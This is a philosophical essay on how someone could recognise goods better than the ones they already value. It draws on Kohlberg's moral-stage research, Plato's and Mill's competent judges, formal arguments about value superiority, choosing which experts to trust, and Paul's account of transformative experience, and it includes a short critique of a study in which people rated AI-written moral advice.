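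On a scale where each stage is worth 100 points, the pupils' reasons averaged 336 for decisions they agreed with and 313 for decisions they didn't. The difference is less than a quarter of a stage, but large enough to matter. Nisan and Koriat suggest that people choose the action for which they can find the best reasons. People may instead choose first and then look harder for reasons on their own side. In either case, the man who believes in blood feuds would probably explain his cousin's view less well than he could if he agreed with it.

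### Sorting reasons from simplistic to wise

The early experiments mostly compared statements a stage or two apart. Boom and colleagues wanted to know whether people could see the order of the whole series of stages. They gave nine statements at a time to 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian school pupils, mostly about 14 or 16 years old. They asked both groups to sort the statements from "simplistic" to "high-minded" and "wise", ignoring whether they agreed with the action each statement recommended.

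The statements came from Kohlberg's scoring manual and represented Stages 1 to 5 and the four steps in between. Everyone sorted three sets, one giving reasons why Heinz shouldn't steal the drug, one giving reasons why he should, and one about a promise. The researchers kept the statements within each set roughly the same length, and higher-stage statements were not reliably more complex grammatically.

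Boom and colleagues then calculated how closely each person's order matched Kohlberg's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Most participants also took a separate test of moral judgement, and the researchers used the scores to divide these participants into three groups.

| Level on the separate test | People | Average age | Average match with Kohlberg's order |
|---|---|---|---|
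| Between Stages 2 and 3 | 45 | 15.1 | 0.33 |
| About Stage 3 | 234 | 19.2 | 0.48 |
| Between Stages 3 and 4 | 163 | 22.9 | 0.62 |

Sorting the statements at random would put about half of all pairs in Kohlberg's order. Very roughly, a match of 0.33 means six pairs in ten are in his order, and 0.62 means a little over seven in ten. The groups also differed in age and schooling, which might explain part of the trend. But among the Dutch students who took the separate test, those with higher scores came closer to Kohlberg's order, and older students came no closer than younger ones.

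The researchers also calculated how far apart each group placed the stages. Two statements are far apart if nearly everyone in the group ranks one below the other, and close together if the group is evenly divided. For the university students, the stages rose clearly up to Stage 4, but Stages 4 and 5 did not differ significantly. For the school pupils, the order flattened out after Stage 3. In general, people could order the statements up to about their own stage and had trouble with those above it, much as Kruger and Dunning's weakest students had trouble marking grammar tests better than their own.

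This limits the 1969 result but doesn't contradict it. A pupil may sense that an argument is better than hers without being able to tell which of several better arguments is best. If the selfish man were like these pupils, he might see that his neighbour and a saint both had better values than his, but he couldn't say which of the two to follow.

The pattern is also much clearer in groups than in individuals. Only 2 of the 749 participants gave the same ranking for all three sets, though with 362,880 ways to order nine statements, even a thoughtful person could easily swap a few. A more serious problem is that few of the students were likely to reason at Stage 5, so the experiment can't show whether people who do would agree that it is higher than Stage 4.

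### The Defining Issues Test

Rest turned the early work on comprehension and preference into a questionnaire, the Defining Issues Test. It presents six dilemmas, including Heinz's, each followed by twelve issues that might matter in deciding. One issue in Heinz's dilemma is whether a community's laws will be upheld (Stage 4), and another is what values should govern how people treat one another (Stage 5). People rate how important each issue is and then rank the four most important. The usual score depends on how highly they rank the issues from Stages 5 and 6.

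The questionnaire is far easier to use than an interview, and Kohlberg teased researchers who relied on it by comparing it to alchemy. Narvaez and Bock (2002) recall the early worry that it couldn't reveal how people reason because it didn't ask them to answer in their own words. Stevens gave both the interview and the questionnaire to people aged 15 to 72 and concluded that they measure different things and aren't interchangeable. A high score on the questionnaire may show only that a person can pick out high-stage reasons.

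Results from the questionnaire also depend on who takes it. In 1978, Davison, Robbins and Swanson found that people's ratings generally fitted Kohlberg's order of stages, but their oldest group was 25 seminary students and 15 doctoral students in moral philosophy. *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment* (Hofmann, Miller and Epstein, 1984) repeated the study with 234 people, and most of the oldest group were graduate students in education. It found no clear order. On the scale derived from the ratings, one version of Stage 5 came out below Stage 2, and the oldest people scored no higher than the youngest. Hofmann and colleagues blamed the questionnaire more than Kohlberg's theory. Another possibility is that people learn to see this order partly by studying ethics.

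### Politics, culture and lofty wording

Emler, Renwick and Malone (1983) argued that the difference between Stages 4 and 5 is really political. Stage 4 stresses law and order, which appeals to conservatives, and Stage 5 stresses rights that can override the law, which appeals more to people on the left. To test this, they asked students to complete the Defining Issues Test twice, once for themselves and once as someone with a different political outlook would. Conservative and moderate students scored higher when they answered as radicals.

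If these students had low scores because they couldn't understand Stage 5, it is hard to see how they could have raised them by pretending. They may have understood Stage 5 and rejected it, or they may only have known which phrases radicals like, without understanding them. The experiment doesn't show which, but it does show that a low score is poor evidence that someone can't understand a higher stage.

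Boom and colleagues admit that politics might explain their own results for the highest stages. Politics is a much less plausible explanation for the results at the lower stages. Conservatives and radicals can agree that fear of prison is a simplistic reason not to steal, and participants in the sorting experiment agreed most about statements like that.

The Defining Issues Test includes a few statements that sound profound but mean nothing, to detect people who choose statements because they sound impressive. One of the statements about Heinz is "whether the essence of living is more encompassing than the termination of dying". Researchers discard the answers of people who rank too many of these statements highly. This removes people who choose almost entirely by tone, but someone who passes the check could still choose a genuine Stage 5 statement because it sounds wise.

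The sorting experiment included no meaningless statements, and its instructions asked for "high-minded" statements at the top, which could easily have led pupils to sort by tone. But if they had sorted only by tone, one might expect them to have put Stage 5 clearly above Stage 3, and they didn't. A better test would ask people who can't paraphrase a high-stage argument to choose between it and nonsense written in the same style. If they reliably chose the argument, they would be responding to more than its tone.

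The stages may also favour one culture's way of talking about morality. Rest and colleagues note that interviewers rarely find anyone at Stage 5 or 6 in any country. They also remark that the people Kohlberg interviewed sounded like the American philosopher John Rawls, while those interviewed by his critic Carol Gilligan sounded like feminists. People's answers may therefore depend partly on what the interviewer is listening for.

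Cultures can also seem to differ in their values more than they do. Nisan and Koriat describe an earlier study by Nisan, in which Israeli city children divided rewards according to how much each child had produced, while children on a kibbutz, a community that values equality highly, tended to divide them equally. Both groups thought that rewards should depend on effort, but the city children took output as a sign of effort, while the kibbutz children assumed that everyone had tried equally hard. Someone who saw only how the children divided the rewards might have wrongly concluded that one group had a higher standard of fairness.

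In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research* (2000), Rest and colleagues respond to such criticisms by leaving open whether moral development is similar everywhere. They also replace the six stages with three broader ways of thinking, based on personal interest, on maintaining society's rules, and on ideals that people can share and examine. But their definition of the top level still excludes some views. A believer who thinks God's will isn't open to question can't reach that level, however carefully she reasons about what God wants.

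### Whether the higher stages are better

Even if every student had sorted the statements as Kohlberg did, this would have shown only that they shared his idea of wisdom. People who grew up with blood feuds might agree just as firmly that revenge is wiser than going to court. The higher stages are also not better just because people reach them later. Narvaez and Gleason report that age and education are the strongest predictors of moral judgement scores, but education may also teach people which reasons other educated people admire.

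Rest and colleagues list the claim that "higher is better" among the core assumptions they share with Kohlberg. They point out that philosophers disagree about the principles that are supposed to guide people at the highest stages. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin served with ten others on an American commission on the ethics of research with human subjects. The members could agree about particular cases, but not about the abstract principles that justified their decisions. If reasoning from principles were clearly the highest kind, one might have expected them to agree more easily about the principles.

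Kohlberg needs an argument to show that one stage is better than another, and there is a good one against Stage 1, the lowest. If prison were the only reason for Heinz not to steal, it would be fine for him to steal anything whenever he was sure of getting away with it. Hardly anyone believes that, so even people who often reason at Stage 1 can see that something is wrong with that reasoning.

A similar argument can be made against Stage 4. A person who judges actions only by the law cannot object to a law that permits slavery. But a defender of Stage 4 can reply that people who decide for themselves which laws to obey have often been wrong, and that a society in which everyone did this might protect nobody's rights. Someone at Stage 3 could follow much of this dispute if somebody explained it, because it depends on familiar things like slavery and broken laws. It is less clear that they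 could tell which side had the better argument, since people who have studied the question for years still disagree.

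## Who can judge between a higher and a lower good

When people can't settle by argument which of two goods is higher, they can ask someone who has experienced both. Plato recommends this in Book IX of the *Republic*, as does the English philosopher John Stuart Mill in *Utilitarianism* (1861). Both compare pleasures and ways of life, so their advice fits a choice between friendship and flattery better than a choice between settling disputes in court and settling them by blood feud.

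### Plato's three judges

Plato (581c–583a) describes a man who loves money, a man who loves honour and a man who loves wisdom. Each says that his own life is the most pleasant. The lover of money, for instance, thinks that honour and learning are worthless unless they pay. Socrates argues that we should believe the lover of wisdom, the philosopher:

1. The best judge of the three pleasures is whoever has the most experience of them and reasons best.
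2. Everyone has known the pleasure of gain since childhood.
3. Everyone who succeeds at what they set out to do receives some honour, so the philosopher knows that pleasure too.
4. Only the philosopher has tasted the pleasure of understanding how things are.
5. The philosopher also reasons best, because argument is the philosopher's tool.
6. So the philosopher is the best judge, and the philosopher says that wisdom is the most pleasant.

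Premise 2 is weaker than it looks, since a child who enjoys getting a coin doesn't know what a miser feels when he counts his fortune. Gibbs (1986), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures*, quotes Alan Ryan's similar objection that a philosopher who indulges half-heartedly can't tell how attractive a debauched life is, any more than a sensualist can discover the pleasures of philosophy by flicking through Hume.

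Gibbs replies that people can judge a life they haven't led if they know what it consists of and something about the people who lead it. Anyone who has been hungry and humiliated for a while can be confident that a destitute labourer's life is worse than their own. Socrates never tried debauchery as a way of life, but he ate and drank, and he knew Alcibiades, a dissolute young politician. He could also compare times when he was free to philosophise with times when he wasn't.

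This is a good reply, but Gibbs says the same reasoning might work in reverse. In the *Symposium*, Alcibiades confesses that Socrates makes him ashamed of his own life. Gibbs also mentions a former British prime minister who regretted never going to university because he believed it would have opened up new realms of experience. Both men had some idea of the worth of a good they had missed. The philosopher's position therefore becomes less special the easier it is to judge a life without having lived it.

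### Mill's competent judges

Mill calls people competent to judge between two pleasures if they have experienced both and can still enjoy both. He also wants them to be in the habit of observing their own feelings. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Only competent judges can compare two pleasures.
2. If all or almost all of them prefer one of the two, and not because they feel morally obliged to, that one is more desirable.
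3. People who know both kinds markedly prefer a life that uses the intellect, the imagination and the moral feelings to a life of bodily pleasure.
4. So the pleasures of these higher faculties are more desirable than bodily ones.

Mill says the judges prefer the higher life even though it brings more discontent. He grants that a fool may be more satisfied than Socrates, but thinks being content is different from being happy. If the fool disagrees, Mill says, it is because he knows only his own side of the question.

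The first premise is modest. Gibbs compares it to asking which of a university's lecture halls has the most seats, a question for somebody who has seen them all. Mill applies it to pain, since only people who have had both toothache and earache can say which is worse. By this standard, the selfish man cannot judge friendship, and his neighbour can compare it with flattery only if she has enjoyed both.

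### Whether the judges detect quality or create it

Mill writes that the judges' preference is what he *means* by a difference in quality. He might be saying that quality consists in the preference, so that friendship is better than flattery because the judges prefer it. Or he might be offering the preference as evidence that the judges are responding to something else that makes friendship better.

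Gibbs thinks Mill must intend the judges' preference as evidence of a pleasure's quality. Otherwise a woman could discover the quality of her own pleasures only by finding out what all the judges had decided, like a citizen who has to learn an election's result before deciding how to vote. Hauskeller (2011) similarly argues in *No Philosophy for Swine* that you might sensibly buy the car your dealer drives, because he probably knows which is best, but his driving it doesn't make it the best.

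The election comparison isn't decisive, because votes create a winner, and voters can have reasons for their choice without knowing the result. But if preference created quality, the judges could never all be wrong. Suppose a drug made every competent judge prefer flattery. It seems more natural to say that the drug had spoiled their judgment than that it had made flattery the higher good.

If the preference is evidence, though, what is it evidence *of*? Hauskeller complains that Mill never says, and that "quality" is only a placeholder for whatever makes one pleasure more valuable than another. Saunders, in *Recent Critics of Mill's Qualitative Hedonism*, replies that Mill hints at an answer when he mentions our sense of dignity. People may refuse to give up poetry for childish games because they think poetry is nobler. Hauskeller thinks this introduces a standard other than pleasure, which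 Mill's theory officially forbids.

Hauskeller may well be right about the theory, but a test can be useful before anyone can explain it. Sailors learned that lemons prevented scurvy long before anyone discovered vitamin C. Similarly, the judges' verdict could help the selfish man rank friendship correctly even if it didn't help him see why friendship is good.

### Superiority in numbers

Mill says that the judges would not give up some pleasures "for any quantity" of another. Suppose, for example, that m years of friendship are worth m, so that every year adds the same amount, and that n years of flattery are worth 10(1 − 2^−n). The first year of flattery then adds 5, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25, and the total never reaches 10.

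| Years | Value of friendship | Value of flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 9.38 |
| 9 | 9 | 9.98 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.99 |

Ten years of friendship are better than any amount of flattery, so friendship is weakly superior to flattery. It isn't strongly superior, because one year of friendship is worse than one year of flattery. If each year of friendship were worth 10 instead of 1, a single year would be better than any amount of flattery, so friendship would be strongly superior.

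Nothing in this example has infinite value. Jonathan Riley, one of Mill's defenders, argued that a higher pleasure must be infinitely better than a lower one, since otherwise enough of the lower pleasure would equal it in value. In *Value Superiority*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) answer that this follows only if we can add up the values of all the units. If each extra year of flattery adds less value than the one before, the total may never equal the value of a higher good, even if that value is finite.

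The table also shows how a competent judge could go wrong. Someone who tried friendship and flattery for one year each, or even nine, would prefer flattery. They would prefer friendship only after ten years of each. Nobody can try *every* amount of flattery, so even the most experienced judge has to guess how the column continues.

Accepting weak superiority without strong superiority means rejecting the plausible rule that replacing part of a whole with something at least as good never makes the whole worse. Cato (2026) considers this rule in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*. Suppose one year of flattery is better than one year of friendship, but ten years of flattery are worth 9.99 and ten years of friendship are worth 10. If the rule held, we could replace the ten years of friendship with flattery, one year at a time, and end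 up with something at least as good. Since we would end up with something worse, the rule fails in this case.

Cato proves that the same thing happens in every such case, provided any two things can be ranked and the rankings are consistent. So anyone who accepts the rule and thinks *enough* friendship beats any amount of flattery has to say that the smallest amount of friendship does too. Karsten Klint Jensen had earlier proved this using a stronger rule. Avoiding this conclusion means saying that the worth of a year of flattery depends on what else is in the life. That seems true, since compliments are more welcome to somebody who rarely hears any.

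### Climbing by small comparisons

Perhaps the selfish man can't compare flattery with deep friendship directly, but could work his way up through a series of goods that differ only a little. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that if the good at the top of such a series is weakly superior to the good at the bottom, then at least one good in the series must be weakly superior to the next one down. Strong superiority implies weak superiority, so the result also covers a series whose top good is strongly superior to its bottom one.

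To see why, suppose that ten years of friendship are better than any amount of flattery, and that companionship comes between them in the series. If ten years of friendship are also better than any amount of companionship, friendship is weakly superior to companionship. If not, some amount of companionship, perhaps forty years, is at least as good as ten years of friendship. Those forty years must then also be better than any amount of flattery, so companionship is weakly superior to flattery. For a longer series, the same argument is repeated. Like Cato's proof, it assumes that any two things can be ranked and that the rankings are consistent.

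The step at which one good is superior to the next can be small, so it may still be possible to climb gradually. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give an example with three goods whose first units are worth 5, 3 and 2, where each extra unit adds half as much as the one before. The next table applies their numbers to friendship, companionship and flattery.

| Good | One year | Two years | Three years | Total never reaches |
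|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| Companionship | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6 |
| Flattery | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

One year of friendship is worth 5, and no amount of flattery is worth even 4, so friendship is strongly superior to flattery. But friendship is only weakly superior to companionship, and companionship is only weakly superior to flattery. Two years of friendship beat any amount of companionship, but three years of companionship beat one year of friendship. Similarly, two years of companionship beat any amount of flattery, but three years of flattery beat one year of companionship.

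Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest two ways to interpret their result. We might conclude that no good is superior to another if a series of small steps connects them. This is tempting for pleasures that differ only in intensity, because it is hard to believe that some amount of one pleasure could be better than any amount of a slightly less intense one. Or we might conclude that superiority needn't be a dramatic difference, which is more plausible for goods such as achievement.

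If superiority can be undramatic, the selfish man can reach a strongly superior good without making a dramatic comparison. But he can't do it by sampling. After a year of each good, he would know only that 5 is more than 3 and 3 is more than 2, and he would have no reason to suspect that any good was superior to another. He would have to think about what happens when the years add up, perhaps by asking people who have had decades of each.

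### Whether Mill needs strong superiority

Some readers, including Roger Crisp, take Mill to mean that the smallest amount of a higher pleasure is better than any amount of a lower one. Crisp's *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997) gives an example that makes this view attractive. A soul has to choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the life of an oyster. The oyster feels only a mild pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath, but its life can be as long as the soul likes. Many people would choose Haydn's 77 years however long the oyster lived.

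But this is a choice between an entire human life and an oyster's, so it supports at most weak superiority. It doesn't show that five minutes as Haydn would be better than a million years as the oyster.

Mill's words don't require the strong form either. As Saunders points out, Mill says only that *if* judges wouldn't give up a pleasure for any quantity of another, we may call it far superior in quality. He doesn't say that every higher pleasure passes this test. He also speaks of measuring quality against quantity, which would be pointless if quality always outweighed quantity.

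Saunders gives the example of Edmund Gettier, who published one short and very influential paper in 1963 and little else of note. A hiring committee might reasonably prefer a philosopher with many papers only slightly worse than Gettier's. But it might also prefer Gettier to someone with any number of papers at the level of an average undergraduate.

Beaumont (2021), in *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence*, reads Mill more strictly. He cites an 1854 diary entry in which Mill says that less of a higher kind of happiness is preferable to more of a lower. But he notes that the published passage mentions only quantities of which the judges' "nature is capable". Nobody is capable of experiencing a million years of flattery, so even on Beaumont's reading, the passage requires only that a higher pleasure be preferable to as much of the lower as one person could experience in a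 lifetime.

I think Mill doesn't need the strong form. He wants to show that someone who believes only pleasure is good can still prefer Socrates's life to a pig's. This requires the quality of a pleasure to matter, and sometimes to matter a great deal.

### When people who know both choose the lower

Hauskeller objects that people who enjoy both opera and sex don't always choose the opera. If they did, they would hardly ever have sex, since it is so easy to find a good book or a concert.

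Mill knew that people often choose what he considered the lower pleasure. He blamed temptation in some cases, and in others he said that people had lost the ability to enjoy higher pleasures, an ability he compared to a tender plant that dies easily in the wrong surroundings. Hauskeller replies that this makes the test circular, because we are supposed to identify the higher pleasures by asking competent judges, but we recognise competent judges by their preference for the higher pleasures.

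Mill could avoid the circularity by testing people's capacity to enjoy higher pleasures separately from their preference for them. Suppose a man has given up opera for television. His wife takes him to *The Magic Flute*, and he notices every wrong note and is moved to tears. He can evidently still enjoy opera. If he goes back to television anyway, and isn't tired or weak-willed, Mill has to count him as a competent judge who prefers the lower pleasure. Mill assumed that such people were very rare, but offered no evidence.

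People often choose the lower pleasure without generally preferring it. Gibbs points out that a very hungry person would rather eat a good meal than think about metaphysics, but takes more interest in the conversation once the meal is half over. Someone who has heard a symphony nine times that day won't enjoy it much the tenth time. To find out which of two pleasures people think is better in itself, we would have to ask them when they were equally ready for both.

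Kristin Schaupp raised a harder problem in *Books before Chocolate?* (2013). People who refuse to give up books for any amount of chocolate may simply like variety, since many of them would also refuse to give up chocolate for any number of books. Gibbs similarly argues that few people would agree to become a pig, but few would agree to spend the next year as a disembodied mind either, even with unlimited time to think.

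Saunders answers that the proper test compares some amount of reading with some amount of chocolate, rather than comparing reading with a life that includes both. That is right, but the test is then much harder to carry out, because hardly anyone has lived with only one of the two.

The first table suggests another answer. Suppose a woman has ten years to divide between friendship and flattery, and the value of her life is the sum of their values. Ten years of friendship are worth 10, but seven years of friendship and three of flattery are worth 7 + 8.75 = 15.75, which is the most she can get. She should keep some flattery, even though enough friendship is better than any amount of it. So a taste for variety is no evidence against weak superiority, though it is good evidence against the idea that a wise person would have only the higher pleasure.

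Beaumont avoids the problem by applying Mill's test to whole ways of life. Socrates can choose dessert over a book without changing his way of life, which has room for both. The test is whether he would swap that life for one in which he could never read or reason. Saunders thinks Mill was probably wrong to move from comparing pleasures to comparing ways of life, because ways of life differ in too many respects at once.

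Mill's own examples have a related weakness. He compares Socrates with a fool and a human being with a pig, and nearly everyone agrees which life is better. Gibbs asks about decent, intelligent people who sometimes enjoy philosophy or music but wouldn't want to devote their lives to them. It isn't clear that they have made a mistake. Mill could say that the most demanding life is best in itself but not best for them, because they would enjoy it less.

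### Whether the judges are fair

A judge can also lose the ability to enjoy the *lower* pleasure. Early in the *Republic*, an old man recalls hearing someone ask the poet Sophocles whether he could still make love. Sophocles replied that he was glad to have escaped it, like a slave who has run away from a savage master. He had known both sex and tragedy, but by Mill's rule he was no longer competent to compare them. If years of philosophy dull people's appetite for parties, many philosophers are not competent to compare those two pleasures either.

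Training may also bias judges. A woman who has spent ten years learning to appreciate opera has a strong motive to believe the time was well spent. Gibbs considers the worry that Mill's evidence may show only the trivial fact that people who stick with a way of life wouldn't want to exchange it for another. A judge who can compare earlier and later periods of her life is in a better position, though she has to rely on her memory of the earlier ones.

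Bad experiences can bias people in the other direction. At the end of the *Republic*, Plato describes dead souls choosing their next lives. Hauskeller notes that several famous people choose to be animals. Agamemnon chooses to be an eagle because his sufferings have made him hate the human race. We probably wouldn't trust his judgment on whether a human life is better than an eagle's.

Mill says that if competent judges disagree, the majority should decide. Hauskeller finds it baffling that they could disagree at all. If they are all competent, he asks, how could any of them be wrong, and why couldn't the mistaken ones be the majority? But competence doesn't have to mean never making a mistake. Good doctors disagree about the same X-ray, and they are still better at reading it than people without medical training.

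The Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785 when to trust a majority. Suppose each judge has a 60% chance of being right and errs independently of the others. A majority of 11 judges will be right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. But if each judge has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of 101 will be right about 2% of the time. And if all the judges picked up the same prejudice at the same school, 101 of them may be hardly more reliable than one. So Hauskeller is right that a majority can be wrong, and Mill needs judges whose training differs.

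### Finding someone to trust

The selfish man can't use any of this until he finds a judge. He knows flattery, so he can tell from talking to his neighbour whether she has ever enjoyed it. It is harder for him to check her other qualification, that she has had real friends. A man who has only ever had business partners might sincerely say that he has had plenty of friends and prefers being flattered, and the selfish man couldn't tell that this man wasn't a competent judge.

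Michael Cholbi raises a similar problem about moral experts, people who reliably know what is right and why. In *Moral Expertise and the Credentials Problem* (2007), he argues that even if such people exist, those who need them can't identify them, because anyone who knew enough to check an expert's advice wouldn't need it. Plato's *Charmides* raises the same difficulty about doctors, but a patient can at least see whether a doctor's other patients recover.

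Cholbi's dilemma is too simple, because people can often check an answer they couldn't have found themselves. They can also understand some parts of morality better than others. The man who believes in blood feuds may know a great deal about loyalty but very little about fairness to strangers. If a judge gives him good advice about loyalty, he has some reason to listen to her about strangers, though not a strong one, since good judgment about family doesn't always extend to other people.

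Alvin Goldman asked more generally how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), he lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with each, how people who assess experts rate them, whether they have interests or biases, and how often they have been right before.

Suppose the selfish man's neighbour says that friendship is better than flattery, and his assistant says that the neighbour is naive. The man may not be able to follow all the neighbour's reasons, but he can notice whether she and the assistant answer each other's objections. Goldman thinks this can be indirect evidence of who knows more. A quick talker can easily fake it, though, by seeming to have an answer to everything.

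Interests are easier to judge. The assistant owes his job to the man's vanity and would lose influence if the man made friends, while the neighbour gains very little by persuading the man. She could still be wrong, but self-interest would not explain why she said something false.

Agreement among more people is stronger evidence only if they reach their opinions at least partly on their own. Goldman points out that if a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone. People have recommended friendship in many societies that had little contact with one another, which makes their agreement better evidence. But most of them also grew up being told that friendship is good, so they may not have reached that opinion entirely on their own.

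Official assessments are less help, because universities certify that people can analyse arguments about friendship, not that they have been good friends. The man might instead ask his neighbours who is at the bedside when somebody on the street is ill, and whom people go to when they are in trouble, since neighbours have better evidence of this than any examiner.

In many fields, the most useful sign of expertise is past success. Someone who knows no astronomy can't calculate when an eclipse will happen, but can see whether an astronomer predicted it correctly. With values, if an adviser correctly predicts that a man will come to enjoy visiting his brother, that may show only that the adviser understands what people come to want. The man has better evidence if people who followed each of two advisers can say whether they regret it. Even then, he has to decide whether their lack of regret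 shows wisdom or habit.

None of Goldman's signs would work for a good that only a more capable mind can enjoy. The selfish man can collect evidence about his neighbour because he lives among people who have friends. If a single being claimed to enjoy something finer than music through an extra sense, the selfish man would have no independent witnesses, assessors or followers to compare. He could only ask whether the being had been honest about other things and what it stood to gain.

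### Rating moral advice

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues compared moral advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's *New York Times* column, The Ethicist. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. They also rated moral justifications from a GPT model above those from a representative sample of Americans.

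These ratings show what people thought of the advice, but they don't show that people recognised good advice. For that, people would have to rate it highly *because* of whatever made it good, and they might instead have been responding to a kind tone, a clear layout or an answer they already agreed with. Developers also use people's ratings to train models like GPT-4o, so we would expect GPT-4o's answers to please people whether or not the advice was wise.

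The model's advice may really have been better, but the study can't show this because it had no independent way to mark the answers. When Kruger and Dunning asked students to grade grammar tests, they could compare the grades with the true scores, but nobody has a set of correct answers to letters to The Ethicist.

A better experiment would use pairs of equally well-written answers, one of which had a flaw that people would agree was serious once they saw it. For example, a woman might ask whether to sell her late mother's house, and one answer might not take into account that her brother still lives there. If readers rated that answer as highly as the other until somebody mentioned the brother, their ratings would be a poor guide to which adviser to trust.

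## Choosing and learning to value what one does not yet value

Suppose the selfish man finds an adviser he trusts, and she tells him that friendship is better than flattery. He still has to decide whether to try to become someone who agrees with her. If he succeeds, he will learn something he can't know now and want different things. An experience that changes a person in both ways is called a transformative experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of falling in love for the first time, whether with a partner, a child, a friend or a pet.

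### Paul's argument

In *Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) asks readers to imagine a one-time chance to become a vampire. The vampires are immortal, fast and strong, and they drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends and relatives have become vampires, and they tell you it is the best thing ever. In Paul's (2019) telling, a friend also explains that you can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one.

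Paul thinks that people deciding whether to have their first child are in a similar position. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues in roughly these steps:

1. To choose rationally, a person has to estimate how good each possible outcome would be and how likely it is.
2. People normally decide whether to have a child by thinking about what it would be like for them.
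3. Nobody can know what it is like to have a child of their own until they have one.
4. Someone who doesn't know what an experience is like can't estimate how good it would be.
5. So people can't rationally decide whether to have a first child in the normal way.

The first premise is the rule from decision theory that people should multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. Paul would accept a rough estimate, but she argues that people who have never had a child can't make even that.

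She supports the third premise with the case of Mary in her black-and-white room, and adds that Mary can't know in advance whether seeing red will delight or terrify her. Similarly, a woman who has never held her own newborn doesn't know whether she will feel joy or, as many parents do, fall into depression.

The conclusion applies equally to people who decide not to have children. Paul isn't against having them, and she dedicates the paper to her own two. Rushton, in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, quotes her explanation that people may be able to decide rationally in some other way. For example, a man might have a child to pass on his genes. But Paul points out that if he hated being a father, that could easily outweigh his satisfaction at having passed them on.

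### Asking people who have done it

Paul argues that people can't learn what having a child is like by asking parents, because hearing about an experience doesn't teach anyone what it is like. She quotes David Lewis, who had never tasted Vegemite and thought no lesson could teach him its taste.

Lewis may have been right about the taste, but people can often know how good or bad something is without knowing what it is like. Someone who has never had kidney stones can be quite sure they are worse than a sore throat, because people who have had both agree. So the fourth premise is doubtful.

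Paul considers a visitor to Australia who divides the possibilities into "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting". She says that he would still need to know *how* delicious or disgusting it might be, and that he can learn this only from experience. But other people can tell him by comparing it with something he knows. A friend who usually likes the same food as he does might say that she would rather eat dry toast for a week than taste Vegemite again.

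Parents disagree more about what having a child is like than people with kidney stones do about what kidney stones are like. Crooked Timber's *What you can't expect when you're expecting* (2013) argues that a woman who has never had a child can't rely on parents who resemble her, because she can't tell which ones do until she has a child and learns how it affects her.

That makes her choice a gamble, but a gamble can be rational. Suppose she puts the value of a childless life at 5. She finds 100 parents who were like her in every way she can check, and 70 of them put the value of having a child at 8 while the other 30 put it at 1. The average is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9, so having a child is the better bet. She doesn't know which group she would join, but a patient can also rationally take a drug that works for 70% of people without knowing whether he is one of them.

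Paul thinks that people can't put any reasonable limits on these values and probabilities. *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (Gelman, 2025) quotes a summary in which Paul and the sociologist Kieran Healy mention findings that many parents are dissatisfied, and say that anyone who tells themselves they knew it would be different for them is rationalizing. This is hard to reconcile with Paul's view, because if other parents' dissatisfaction can show that a woman is too confident, it must be evidence about what would happen to her. Gelman, a statistician, still thinks, as he did in 2013, that people can make this decision rationally.

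A person with no idea of the probabilities could instead choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule is sensible for ordering dinner in an unfamiliar restaurant. But Crooked Timber describes a woman called Suzy, who believes she would love to have a baby. If having a child and bitterly regretting it is worse than not having one, then under this rule Suzy should stay childless, and so should everybody else. Paul adds that the rule doesn't avoid her own argument, because people still need to know how bad each outcome would be.

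Every vampire recommends becoming one, but this may show only that the change makes people love being vampires. Better surveys wouldn't solve this problem, because there is already no doubt that you would recommend the change too.

### Imagining it, or choosing to find out

People can also try to imagine the experience by drawing on experiences they have already had. Paul says that looking after nieces and nephews teaches someone how to change a nappy but not what it is like to raise their own child. In an exchange that Gelman published in *Transformative experiences* (2015), Paul explains that the transformative part is the attachment between parent and child, which depends partly on what the particular child is like.

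Choosing whether to have a child doesn't require imagining the particular child in advance, which nobody can do. A woman who raised her younger sister already knows a lot about broken sleep, boredom, worry and pride. She is closer to Hume's man with one missing shade of blue than to Mary. She may underestimate how strong the attachment will be, but she can correct for that if parents consistently tell her that everyone does. Imagination helps much less with choosing whether to become a vampire, because nobody has had an experience close to a vampire's.

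Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Transformative Experience* describes Paul's own solution, which is to base the choice on the value of discovering what an experience is like, whether or not it turns out to be good. You would then decide whether to become a vampire based on how much you wanted to find out what it is like.

Curiosity about what an experience is like is a good reason to try an unfamiliar fruit, because fruit is cheap and one can stop after the first taste. It is a worse reason to have a child, who might reasonably hope that their parents had other reasons too. Curiosity also gives no reason to choose a higher good over a lower one. Somebody who wanted only to learn what an experience was like would have no reason to prefer friendship to opium addiction, since both would teach them something new.

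### Weighing present and future selves

Even a woman who knew exactly what being a parent was like, and how it would change her, would still have to decide whether to become one. She might care most about her career now and know that as a mother she would care more about her child. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew asks which set of values she should use to decide. He came to the question while deciding whether to adopt a child, and he also applies it to people considering emigrating to a country whose values they would probably absorb.

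Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group of selves with different values, and choosing as that group would. One simple way for a group to choose is to average its members' values, giving some members more weight than others.

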